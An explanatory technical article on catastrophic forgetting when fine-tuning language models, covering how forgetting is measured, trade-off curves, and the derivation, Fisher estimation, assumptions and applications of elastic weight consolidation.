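# Continual-learning constraints in fine-tuning: protecting a pre-trained model's abilities while it learns new tasks

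## Forgetting during fine-tuning and how it is measured

Fine-tuning is further training of a machine-learning model that has already learned from a broad body of data. Its purpose is usually narrow, such as improving the model's answers to legal questions or teaching it to use a company's software tools correctly. The new training often damages abilities the model already had. A language model may get worse at arithmetic, at languages other than English, at following instructions exactly or at refusing dangerous requests. Researchers call this loss forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Preventing it is a goal of continual learning, the study of training a model on one task after another.

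How much a model forgets varies widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut scores on general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued the models' original kind of training on newer text, and the best training variant of each model stayed within 0.01 of its starting accuracy (on a scale from 0 to 1), averaged over thirteen general tests. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models before and after widely used training recipes and found far less forgetting than the continual-learning literature had led them to expect.

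### What training changes, and why old abilities suffer

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how bad those predictions are. For a text x₁, …, x_N, it is normally −Σ log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that came next. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these steps.

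Pre-training applies this procedure to a very large, mixed collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the pre-trained weights and applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example inputs with target outputs. Its loss counts only the target tokens.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. For such a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. The rank is the inner dimension that B and A share. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the rank is 16, the correction has about 131,000 trainable values, compared with 16.8 million values in W.

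Freezing a model's original weights does not by itself protect its abilities, because its outputs depend on the sum of those weights and the trained update. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a memory-saving version of LoRA to teach a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to label the sentiment of texts with codes. Accuracy on old prompts that the model had answered correctly before this training fell from 100% to 5.43%. The old set was small (23 prompts, over eight training runs) and accuracy on it could only fall, so the figure does not estimate average damage. But it shows that LoRA alone does not reliably protect existing abilities.

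Training a model on sentiment labels can harm its other abilities, such as its French, because the loss is computed only on the new examples. None of those examples are in French, so a training step can lower the loss while making the model's French worse. In the survey *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain that the constraints old data would impose on optimisation are absent while the model learns the new task.

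In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 2 million weights on addition, then on reversing digits, then on sorting them, then on addition modulo 1,000. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. The forgetting disappeared when they included examples of the earlier tasks in the loss. But they also found that in small models trained almost to the limit of what they could store, new material displaced old material even when the loss included a term to protect the old material.

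Continual-learning methods protect a model's earlier abilities in three ways. Penalties add a term to the loss that grows as the model's weights or outputs move away from those of the original. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced one such penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which limits changes to each weight more strongly the more that weight matters to earlier tasks. Replay trains on old examples, or similar ones, alongside the new ones. Gradient constraints correct any update that would raise the loss on stored old examples. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced a method of this kind, known as GEM.

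### Two meanings of "old task"

Research on continual learning deals with two kinds of forgetting, which Shi and colleagues call vertical and horizontal. Vertical forgetting is the loss of abilities gained in pre-training, which could happen when a hospital adapts a general model to medical notes. Pre-training counts as a single old task here, but it is so broad that nobody can list everything the model learned from it. Horizontal forgetting occurs across a series of fine-tuning tasks. If a company fine-tunes a model on news classification in March, customer complaints in June and invoices in September, training on the invoices may make the model worse at classifying news.

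The practical difference is access to data. The company had its news examples in March and could save a few hundred of them. Methods such as EWC and replay need old data at some point, either to work out which weights matter or to train on again. The hospital most likely never had the pre-training data. According to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), replaying that data is rarely possible because, for most modern language models, it is partly or wholly proprietary. The alternative is to use a substitute, either public text or text that the model itself generates, but how well it covers the original data is uncertain in each case.

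A method that preserves a model's performance on a sequence of new tasks may still fail to protect the abilities the model had before the sequence. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest case in *TRACE*, a benchmark that measures both kinds of forgetting. They trained chat models on eight tasks in a row, with 5,000 examples each, including Chinese stance detection, code completion and German text simplification. With replay, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model finished the sequence scoring an average of 2.6 points higher on the earlier tasks than it had just after learning them. But its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics that was not part of the sequence, fell from 26.08 to 3.03.

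Some of that fall may come from the form of the answers. Models do better on GSM8K when they work through problems step by step, but the arithmetic tasks in the sequence had only numbers as targets. Wang and colleagues suspect that the missing reasoning steps caused much of the harm. Whatever the cause, users still get fewer correct answers. The problem is not limited to replay. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) tested several LoRA-based continual-learning methods on the same eight tasks and found that general abilities often declined under them too.

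### Measures of forgetting

The basic measure is a subtraction. Write θ₀ for the weights before fine-tuning, θ_T for the weights after it, and A_old for the score on some test of a prior ability. Then

forgetting = A_old(θ₀) − A_old(θ_T),

and a positive value means a loss. For a sequence of T tasks the standard measure is backward transfer, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined. Let R(i, j) be the accuracy on task j just after the model has finished training on task i. Then

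backward transfer = [1/(T − 1)] · Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)], with i running from 1 to T − 1.

Each bracket compares the final score on a task with the score right after the model learned it, so forgetting is negative here. (Wang and colleagues divide by T instead of T − 1, which shrinks their figures slightly.) No term in the formula refers to the model before the first task, so backward transfer could look good in TRACE even though the model lost mathematical ability. *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models* (2025) sensibly computes backward transfer on the sequence alone and reports the original model's programming ability separately.

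A method that learns little can also score well on backward transfer, because it has little to forget. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments with images of rotated digits, a separate small network for each task necessarily had a backward transfer of zero, but its average accuracy was only 0.56. They recommend considering backward transfer together with average final accuracy.

There are two common measures of the abilities that come from pre-training. One is the loss on text that resembles the pre-training data. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) pre-trained a small GPT-2 model on a public collection of web text, fine-tuned it, and measured its loss on held-out text from the same collection. The loss started at 3.010 per token, which means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about one in twenty. This measure is sensitive and reflects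 many abilities at once, but a rise of 0.05, for example, is hard to interpret. Marek and colleagues express such a rise as lost training. If a model's loss rises to the level it would have had with 10% fewer pre-training tokens, the model has in effect lost the benefit of that 10%.

Forgetting can also be measured by running benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. MMLU is the usual choice for general knowledge. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which fine-tunes on a manufacturer's technical material, uses all 14,042 of its multiple-choice questions, spread over 57 subjects. However, the amount of forgetting measured depends on the benchmark. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) describes an 80-billion-weight Qwen model trained on legal data. Relative to the original, its scores barely changed on a harder version of MMLU (+0.4%) and on IFEval, a test of instruction following (+0.7%),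 but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. In the tests reported in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026), most of the loss was in abilities that require the model to write something (code, mathematics, refusals), while scores on tests with fixed answer options barely changed. A study that checks only MMLU is therefore likely to underestimate forgetting.

Average accuracy can also hide losses. If a model loses twenty answers out of a hundred and gains twenty others, its accuracy is unchanged. Harmon and colleagues object that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count the items that flip from right to wrong. Some of these flips come from guessing. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no test, both before and after fine-tuning, will flip from right to wrong on about a quarter of the items. For a test with k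 options and accuracies p before and q after, they therefore subtract (1 − p)(1 − q)/(k − 1), the share of items expected to flip by chance. This correction makes the crude assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. Even when more items flip than chance would predict, the knowledge may have become harder to elicit rather than lost.

Safety behaviour needs a separate score, usually the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A rise in ASR means forgetting, but a fall is not always an improvement, because a model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, therefore also count refusals of harmless requests that look dangerous.

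### Why two methods need two curves

Whichever measures are used, one run of a method yields two numbers, one for performance on the new task and one for retention of the old abilities. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) observes that leaving the model alone gives perfect retention. To maximize learning, one can train more weights, faster and for longer. Changing the settings can move any method between these extremes, so a single pair of numbers reflects the settings as much as the method.

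Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to use software tools and measured retention on a suite of tests of prior abilities. Two runs of plain SFT differed only in learning rate and batch size. The gentler run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on retention. Anyone who compared a new protective method with the harsher run alone could credit the method with a nine-point gain in retention that plain SFT could achieve with gentler settings.

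A trade-off curve removes much of this ambiguity. The experimenter runs each method over a range of settings, plots every result, and keeps the best retention reached at each level of new-task performance. If one method's curve lies above another's throughout, that method is better on those measures. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much new-task performance is needed. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) already used such curves to compare training methods for neural networks.

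Comparing fine-tuning methods across a range of learning rates can reverse the ranking found at a single rate. LoRA has a reputation for forgetting less than full fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues reproduced this result when they compared the methods only at the learning rate that was best for each on the new task. When they varied the learning rate, they found for every LoRA result a full fine-tuning result that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. This held for GPT-2 and, on mathematics data, for a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates) as pre-training. Two models are not many, but the earlier ranking relied on one learning rate per method, which was not enough to support it.

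Joshi and colleagues consider two rules for picking one model from the curve. The first is to maximise the sum of the new-task gain and the change in prior ability. The second is to fix a tolerable drop in prior ability, such as 2 points, and take the largest new-task gain within it. Both rules involve a judgement about how much the old abilities are worth, and readers who see the whole curve can make that judgement themselves.

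### A model with two weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, makes these ideas concrete, and later sections use it to compare methods. Its losses are

old loss = ½(10a² + 0.1b²)

new loss = ½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²).

Training starts at (0, 0), which represents the end of pre-training, with the old loss at its minimum of 0. From there, a change in a raises the old loss a hundred times as much as an equal change in b. The new loss weights a and b equally and is lowest when both are 1. A quadratic reasonably approximates the loss for small changes to a real model. Liu and colleagues approximate the pre-training loss in the same way, reasoning that its gradient is close to zero once pre-training is over.

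The gradient of the new loss at (0, 0) is (−1, −1), so plain fine-tuning raises a and b equally until they reach (1, 1). There the new loss is 0 and the old loss is 5.05, of which 5 comes from a and 0.05 from b.

| Point (a, b) | How one gets there | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | start | 1 | 0 |
| (0.29, 0.29) | plain fine-tuning, stopped early | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | plain fine-tuning, stopped halfway | 0.25 | 1.26 |
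| (1, 1) | plain fine-tuning, run to the end | 0 | 5.05 |
| (0, 1) | moving b alone | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The points on the diagonal form the trade-off curve of plain fine-tuning with early stopping. The point (0, 1) improves on that curve because it has the same new loss as the run stopped at 0.29 and about a ninth of that run's old loss. To reach it, a method needs the information that a matters to the old task and b hardly does, which the new loss doesn't contain.

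## Elastic weight consolidation: holding important weights in place

The simplest way to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original is to penalise every weight for moving. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, call this penalty L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". Write θ* for the weights before fine-tuning. Training then minimises

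L_new(θ) + (α/2) Σ (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where the sum runs over all weights. With α = 0 this is plain fine-tuning, and with a very large α the weights hardly move at all.

Li and colleagues started from image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet (objects) or Places 365 (scenes) and fine-tuned them on smaller collections, such as photographs of dog breeds. They compared L2-SP with weight decay, the usual penalty, which pulls weights towards zero. Fine-tuning with weight decay lowered accuracy on the original task by 14.1 to 24.1 points. With L2-SP the drop was 3.6 to 5.3 points, and accuracy on the new tasks was 1.1 to 4.6 points higher than with weight decay. The new collections had only 30 to 100 training images per class, so keeping the weights near their pre-trained values probably also reduced overfitting. Weight decay is a weak baseline, though, because it pulls the weights away from those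 values.

L2-SP penalizes all weights with the same strength α, regardless of their importance to the old task. If the new loss is quadratic with curvature h in some direction, the weights move a fraction h/(h + α) of the way to the new optimum in that direction. With α fixed, how far they move therefore depends only on the new task's loss. EWC keeps the quadratic penalty but sets its strength for each weight according to that weight's importance to the old task.

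### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive those strengths by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the steps in more detail. Let D_A be the old data and D_B the new data. Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A).

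The first term on the right is the new loss with its sign reversed, summed over the new examples. The last term does not depend on θ, so it does not affect training. The middle term, p(θ | D_A), contains all the information from the old data. It is the posterior distribution after the old task and serves as the prior for the new one. If we could compute this term for every θ, we would not need the old data again.

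For a neural network it is not possible, so EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on its peak. The old training ended at θ*. If that is a minimum of −log p(θ | D_A), the slope there is zero, and the leading term of a Taylor expansion is quadratic:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*) + constant.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It is also the precision matrix of the Gaussian, so a large entry on its diagonal marks a weight that the old data constrain tightly.

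Computing H directly takes a lot of computation. For a model that predicts the old data well, H is close to N_A · F, where N_A is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. EWC drops the additional term from the original prior. F requires only first derivatives, which ordinary training code already computes, and the curvature it gives is never negative.

Even so, F has one entry for every pair of weights. A model with 7 billion weights would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ of them. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, one value F_i per weight, and treats all the other entries as zero. It also replaces N_A with an adjustable number λ. The loss becomes

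L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)².

Taken literally, the derivation fixes λ. If L_new is an average over N_B new examples, λ should equal N_A/N_B, which would be a million for a model pre-trained on ten trillion tokens and fine-tuned on ten million. In practice people tune λ, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose 400 for their video game experiments. The Bayesian argument therefore determines how stiff each weight should be relative to the others, while λ sets the balance between preserving old abilities and learning the new task.

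### The two-weight example solved

In the earlier example with weights a and b, the old loss has curvature 10 in a and 0.1 in b. Using these values as F with λ = 1, EWC minimises

½((a − 1)² + (b − 1)²) + ½(10a² + 0.1b²).

Each weight can be solved for separately. Setting the derivatives to zero gives a = 1/11 ≈ 0.091 and b = 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909.

| Penalty | End point (a, b) | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
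| EWC, λ = 1 | (0.091, 0.909) | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| Plain distance, α ≈ 1.82 | (0.354, 0.354) | 0.417 | 0.63 |

For the same loss on the new task, the plain distance penalty leaves the loss on the old task almost eight times as high as elastic weight consolidation does. It does no better than stopping plain fine-tuning early, since both methods end on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

EWC does so well here because the penalty is exactly the old loss. Minimising the sum of the penalty and the new loss is therefore the same as training on both tasks at once, which is the best possible result for a method without the old data. In a real model the penalty only approximates the old loss, and how closely it does so depends on the premises examined below.

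### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on images of handwritten digits. They created each task by choosing a random pixel order and applying it to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. A small network then learned the tasks in sequence. With plain training, it forgot the first task as it learned the second. An equal penalty on all weights reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks and stayed accurate on all of them. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison and added a version with rotated digits. They also found much less forgetting with EWC, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

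The second test used Atari video games. A single network played ten games in a random order and returned to each several times. Each game's score was capped at 1 (human level or better), so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC, the total stayed below 1. With EWC, the network learned to play several games, though it scored lower than ten separate networks. The system also had other aids to memory: a few weights reserved for each game, a module that recognised which game was being played, and a separate short-term store of recent experience for each game. But comparison with the network without EWC shows that the penalty made a large difference.

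Both tests were run under conditions that favour EWC and may not hold in fine-tuning: the networks were small, the experimenters had the old data when they measured F, and the tasks had clear boundaries. Li and colleagues' experiments are closer to fine-tuning, and the Fisher values added little there. Weighting the L2-SP penalty by F reduced the loss of accuracy on the original task by a further 0.4 to 0.6 points, while accuracy on the new tasks stayed the same or fell by up to 0.4 points. Li and colleagues chose the penalty strength for new-task accuracy alone, so their results don't show how the two penalties compare across the full range of trade-offs between old-task and new-task accuracy.

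### Computing the Fisher values

The diagonal Fisher value of a weight is

F_i = E_x E_y [(∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²], evaluated at θ*,

where x is an input from the old data and y is an output drawn from the model's own probabilities for that input. The derivative measures how strongly the log probability of y reacts to a small change in the weight. Squaring it and averaging over inputs and outputs gives F_i.

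The original paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found several versions in use. The exact version computes the gradient for every possible output and weights each squared gradient by that output's probability. This is practical with ten classes but not with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A version that needs less computation draws one output per input from the model's probabilities, which is correct on average. The empirical Fisher uses the correct answer from the data set instead of an output drawn from the model. The crudest version, which is probably also the most common, adds up the gradients of a whole batch before squaring, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. For example, two gradients of +1 and −1 give 0, although the average of their squares is 1.

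On a sequence of five tasks made from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, van de Ven measured a final accuracy of 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact Fisher, 83.3% with the empirical Fisher and 83.4% with the batched version. The standard errors were around 0.7 points, so the advantage of the exact version is plausible but not firmly established. Computing the exact Fisher on only 500 examples gave 84.6% and saved about a third of the total training time. The choice of version had a larger effect on the λ needed. On an easier sequence of digit tasks, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. A λ copied from a paper that computed F differently may therefore make the penalty too weak to have any effect.

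The battery study *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) first estimated F by averaging squared mini-batch gradients after training had converged, which gave a penalty about 10⁻⁴ times the size of the data loss. It then measured F at the tenth epoch instead, while the gradients were still sizeable. Raising λ would have been the more natural remedy, because the derivation applies only at a minimum.

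A larger λ can make up for Fisher values that are all too small by the same factor, but it cannot correct their proportions, which the empirical Fisher gets wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and its single weight is the difference between their scores. If the model gives probability p to the correct answer, the true Fisher value is p(1 − p), which is exactly the curvature of the loss, while the empirical value is (1 − p)². The true value is about 9 times as large for an example at p = 0.9 as for one at p = 0.99, but the empirical value is 100 times as large. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) concludes that, for optimisation in general, the two versions agree under certain conditions, but these are unlikely to hold in practice.

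Examples that the model already handles well therefore contribute almost nothing to the penalty, though they may be the ones a user wants to keep. In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) trained a small network on 512 points after flipping 5% of the labels. The mislabelled points supplied 78% of the total importance under the empirical Fisher, so the penalty would mostly have protected the network's response to errors in the data. Dividing each example's contribution by the squared size of its loss gradient at the outputs reduced the mislabelled points' share to 5%. The same correction raised final accuracy by 2.0 points over ordinary EWC on a sequence of image tasks (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1), but made no clear difference on language tasks.

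Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, report much larger gains from another repair. They reverse the signs of the model's output scores while computing F, so confident answers produce large gradients. A classifier that learned 50 kinds of image and then ten more groups of five finished with 58.9% accuracy, compared with 5.8% for ordinary EWC. That baseline is suspiciously low, and an unsuitable λ may account for part of the gap, because Liu and Chang built their experiments on PyCIL, a software library that van de Ven lists among those using the batched shortcut. When Wiest tested the same repair on other tasks, it did far better than ordinary EWC at image segmentation but slightly worse at classification (56.9% against 59.8%).

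### What the derivation assumes

Even with a good estimate of F, the penalty approximates the old loss only if the starting weights are near a minimum of that loss, the loss is roughly quadratic over the distance the weights move, the diagonal captures its shape, and the data used to estimate F represents the ability being protected.

The assumption that the old weights are at a minimum of the old loss is reasonable when a network has just finished training on the old task, as in the digit experiments. It is less safe when the loss to be protected is not the one that training minimised. Suppose a developer wants to protect a chat model's refusals and measures F on a collection of refusals written by someone else. The model's weights need not be at a minimum of the loss on that collection. If the loss has a slope there, it can rise in proportion to the distance the weights move, and the quadratic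 penalty omits this linear increase. In the two-weight example, adding 0.5b to the old loss leaves its curvature unchanged, so EWC still ends at b = 0.909. The added term raises the old loss by 0.45 at that point, but the penalty for moving b is only 0.04.

Wiest offers a justification for EWC that does not require the old parameters θ* to be at a minimum of the old loss. Suppose the aim is to keep the loss on each old example unchanged. To first order, a small move from θ* to θ changes the loss on example n by g_n · (θ − θ*), where g_n is that example's gradient at θ*. Squaring these changes and averaging them gives a quadratic penalty whose matrix is exactly the empirical Fisher. This justifies the formula but changes its purpose, because the penalty discourages improvement on an old example as much as deterioration.

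The Taylor expansion is accurate only near θ*, and fine-tuning may move the weights further away. For example, adding b⁴ to the old loss doesn't change its curvature at θ*, but it raises that loss by 0.68 at the point where EWC stops. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found signs of a similar problem when they added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values carry some information about importance. But noise confined to weights that were completely irrelevant according to F should have done no harm, and it did as much as the noise concentrated on low-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

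If a diagonal entry of the full Fisher matrix is zero, every other entry in its row and column is also zero, so dropping those entries loses nothing and probably didn't cause that result. More likely, the noise was too large for the approximation to hold, or the sample used to estimate F was too small. For instance, if a unit is off on every sampled input, its incoming weights have a Fisher value of zero, but a large enough change could switch the unit on. EWC computes F once and keeps it fixed, so it cannot correct for such changes during fine-tuning.

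The diagonal fails for a different reason, because it ignores how weights act together. If the old loss in the two-weight example is instead 5(a − b)², it depends only on the difference between the weights. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then leaves the old loss unchanged and solves the new task completely. But the curvature in each weight alone is 10, so diagonal EWC with λ = 1 stops at (0.091, 0.091), where the new loss is still 0.83. The penalty prevents most of the learning, even though the full move would have done no damage. The diagonal can also err in the opposite direction. Moving to (1, −1) raises the old loss by 20, but the diagonal penalty is only 10. If a thousand weights interact in this way, the penalty can be too small by a factor of a thousand.

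It is hard to measure how common this is in real networks because the full matrix rarely fits in memory. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator small enough for them to compute the full matrix. The diagonal captured almost none of it, with a relative error close to 1.0 at every noise level they tested. Much of the matrix lay along a single direction, the average gradient, so they penalised movement along that direction instead, which took about as much computation as using the diagonal. Combined with replay of generated images, this penalty reduced forgetting more than diagonal EWC did. The experiment shows that a trained network can violate the diagonal premise almost completely. However, their theoretical argument relies on how diffusion models respond to very noisy images, so it gives no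 reason to expect the same structure in a language model.

The last premise concerns the data used to estimate F, which is an average over a sample of inputs. A weight that matters only for inputs outside the sample gets a value near zero. If someone estimates F for a multilingual model from English text, weights used only for French will look free to change. Rare abilities have a similar problem even when the sample includes them, since one French page among a thousand English ones adds little to the average. The digit and Atari experiments avoided this problem because each old task came with its own data. When the old abilities come from pre-training, the choice of sample determines which ones EWC protects.

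### Memory, longer sequences and other importance measures

EWC stores three values for each weight: its current value, its old value and its Fisher value. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts EWC's memory requirement at three times that of the original model, and gives this as one reason why the method is difficult to apply to large pre-trained models. At two bytes per value, a model with 7 billion weights needs 42 gigabytes instead of 14, before counting the gradients and the optimiser's records.

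The requirement need not grow with the number of tasks, although the original description suggests it might. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a separate penalty for each earlier task, keeping the weights close to their values after that task. Huszár showed that this counts early tasks twice. The weights after task B already reflect the penalty that held them near task A's solution, so a second penalty around that solution adds the same evidence again. The correct version keeps one penalty, centred on the weights from the most recent task, and adds up the Fisher values of all earlier tasks.

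An example with a single weight shows the difference. Let tasks A, B and C have losses ½θ², ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ − 2)². Training on all three at once gives θ = 1. Training on A and then B using EWC with λ = 1 gives θ = 0.5. If task C is then trained with separate penalties around 0 and 0.5, θ ends at 0.83, too close to A's optimum. A single penalty of double strength around 0.5 gives exactly 1. The error from separate penalties does not arise when someone fine-tunes a pre-trained model only once, and over longer sequences careful tuning of λ can hide it.

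Other methods keep the quadratic penalty but replace F with a different measure of importance. Synaptic intelligence records how much each weight contributed to the fall in the loss during the old training. It therefore can't be used on most downloaded models, which come with the final weights but no record of how training reached them. Memory-aware synapses measures how much the overall size of the model's outputs changes when a weight changes, which requires inputs but no correct answers. Liu and Chang point out that this method also protects weights behind large negative output scores, which belong to answers the model would almost never give, and so leaves less freedom to learn the new task. Benzing (2020) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that the three measures are related, so the choice between them may matter less than it appears.

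## Weight penalties applied to pre-trained models

EWC's assumptions are easiest to meet when the people who fine-tune a model also trained it, because they still have the old data. Machine translation was such a case before large language models took over the field. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019) trained translation models on general text, mainly news and film subtitles, with 323 to 730 million English words per language pair. They then fine-tuned the models on patent abstracts, with 0.8 to 3.2 million words. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one.

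| Direction | General text, before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 16.2 |
| German to English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 26.6 |
| English to Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 16.8 |
| Russian to English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.5 |
| English to Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese to English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

EWC recovered between 54% and 85% of the performance lost in ordinary fine-tuning. On patents, the new domain, the EWC models in the table scored at least as well as the ordinarily fine-tuned ones. Thompson and colleagues tried three learning rates and four penalty strengths and plotted the trade-off curves. EWC beat an earlier output penalty at every point of the curve in five of the six directions. The plots show ordinary fine-tuning only as a single point, however, and a lower learning rate might have closed part of its gap with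 EWC.

Thompson and colleagues made only a rough estimate of the Fisher values, using the batched shortcut that van de Ven later criticised, and rescaled them to an average of 1. In a preliminary test on Russian to English, using 500,000 sentences or the whole corpus made no meaningful difference. EWC may work even with a poor estimate of the Fisher values, or the individual values may have hardly mattered and any pull towards the old weights would have worked. A run with the same value for every weight would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they did not report one.

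Translation systems now often start from a general language model, which has many more abilities to lose. *Selective projection decay*, one of the methods described in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), pulls a group of weights back towards their pre-trained values only when a gradient test suggests that the update is heading towards a higher loss. The paper concludes that methods which reduce forgetting in general do not preserve a model's ability to follow translation-specific instructions.

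### Teaching Gemma 2 Lithuanian

In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Full-Parameter Continual Pre-Training of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) applied EWC to all 2 billion weights of the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 language model. They trained the model to predict the next token on Lithuanian web pages, using 10% of the Lithuanian part of the public CulturaX collection. They did not have the model's pre-training data, so they estimated F by computing the empirical Fisher on the MMLU benchmark instead.

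They trained the model six times, with λ set to 0, 10², 10³, 10⁶, 10⁹ and 10¹², and ran seven benchmarks in English and Lithuanian, including MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a test of school science). The accuracies appear only in graphs. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below the original model's on most of the tests. With λ between about 10² and 10⁹, the model kept its English scores much better, and between 10³ and 10⁹ it also kept its ability to solve the mathematics problems in GSM8K. At 10¹² it hardly changed from the original.

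Training on languages other than Lithuanian can also cause the loss of mathematics seen at λ = 0. In *PACUTE* (2026), the base version of the same Gemma model was trained further on Filipino text, and its accuracy on multiple-choice addition problems fell from 68.7% to between 14% and 18%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had probably lost more than arithmetic. It may also have acquired a bias towards certain wrong options.

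The useful range of λ spans a factor of ten million, probably because Fisher values in a large model differ by many orders of magnitude. Raising λ would then fix more and more weights in place, starting with the most important, instead of slowing all of them at once. For a single weight, the range is much narrower. If the new loss is quadratic, a hundredfold increase in λ is enough to cut the weight's movement toward its new optimum from 91% of the distance to 9%.

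The Lithuanian results are harder to interpret. With EWC, the model beat the original Gemma 2 on five of the seven Lithuanian benchmarks, and Šliogeris and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped it learn the language by preserving knowledge that was useful for the new task. However, these benchmarks are Lithuanian versions of the English tests. A model that has kept its mathematics and science will do better on them even if its Lithuanian is no better, so the scores reflect both old and new abilities. To measure the language more directly, the researchers had the model answer Lithuanian questions and used another model, known for its good Lithuanian grammar, to calculate how improbable the answers were. The answers looked natural for λ below 10⁹ and less so as λ rose further. This supports the view that a moderate penalty leaves room to learn the language, but not that it speeds up the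 learning.

### What a benchmark can stand in for

Using MMLU both to estimate F and to test the result is likely to overstate how much general knowledge survived training, because the penalty most strongly protects the weights that matter for those questions. The answers do not leak into the model in the usual way, since the penalty only pulls weights back to their original values and cannot teach the model an answer it did not know.

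The other six benchmarks are a fairer test, though most also consist of short multiple-choice questions. GSM8K differs most from MMLU because the model has to work out a solution, and the model's retained ability to do this is the best evidence that the protection extended beyond the reference data. The two benchmarks still overlap somewhat, since several of MMLU's 57 subjects are mathematical. The tests did not cover programming, refusals of harmful requests or any third language, so they could not detect damage to these abilities, which Fisher values from MMLU may leave unprotected.

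The premise that training starts from a minimum of the old loss is also doubtful here, because nobody trained Gemma 2 solely to answer MMLU questions correctly. At some larger values of λ, the trained model scored higher than the original on English GSM8K and TruthfulQA. These gains could be noise, but they are also consistent with the original weights not being optimal for these tasks.

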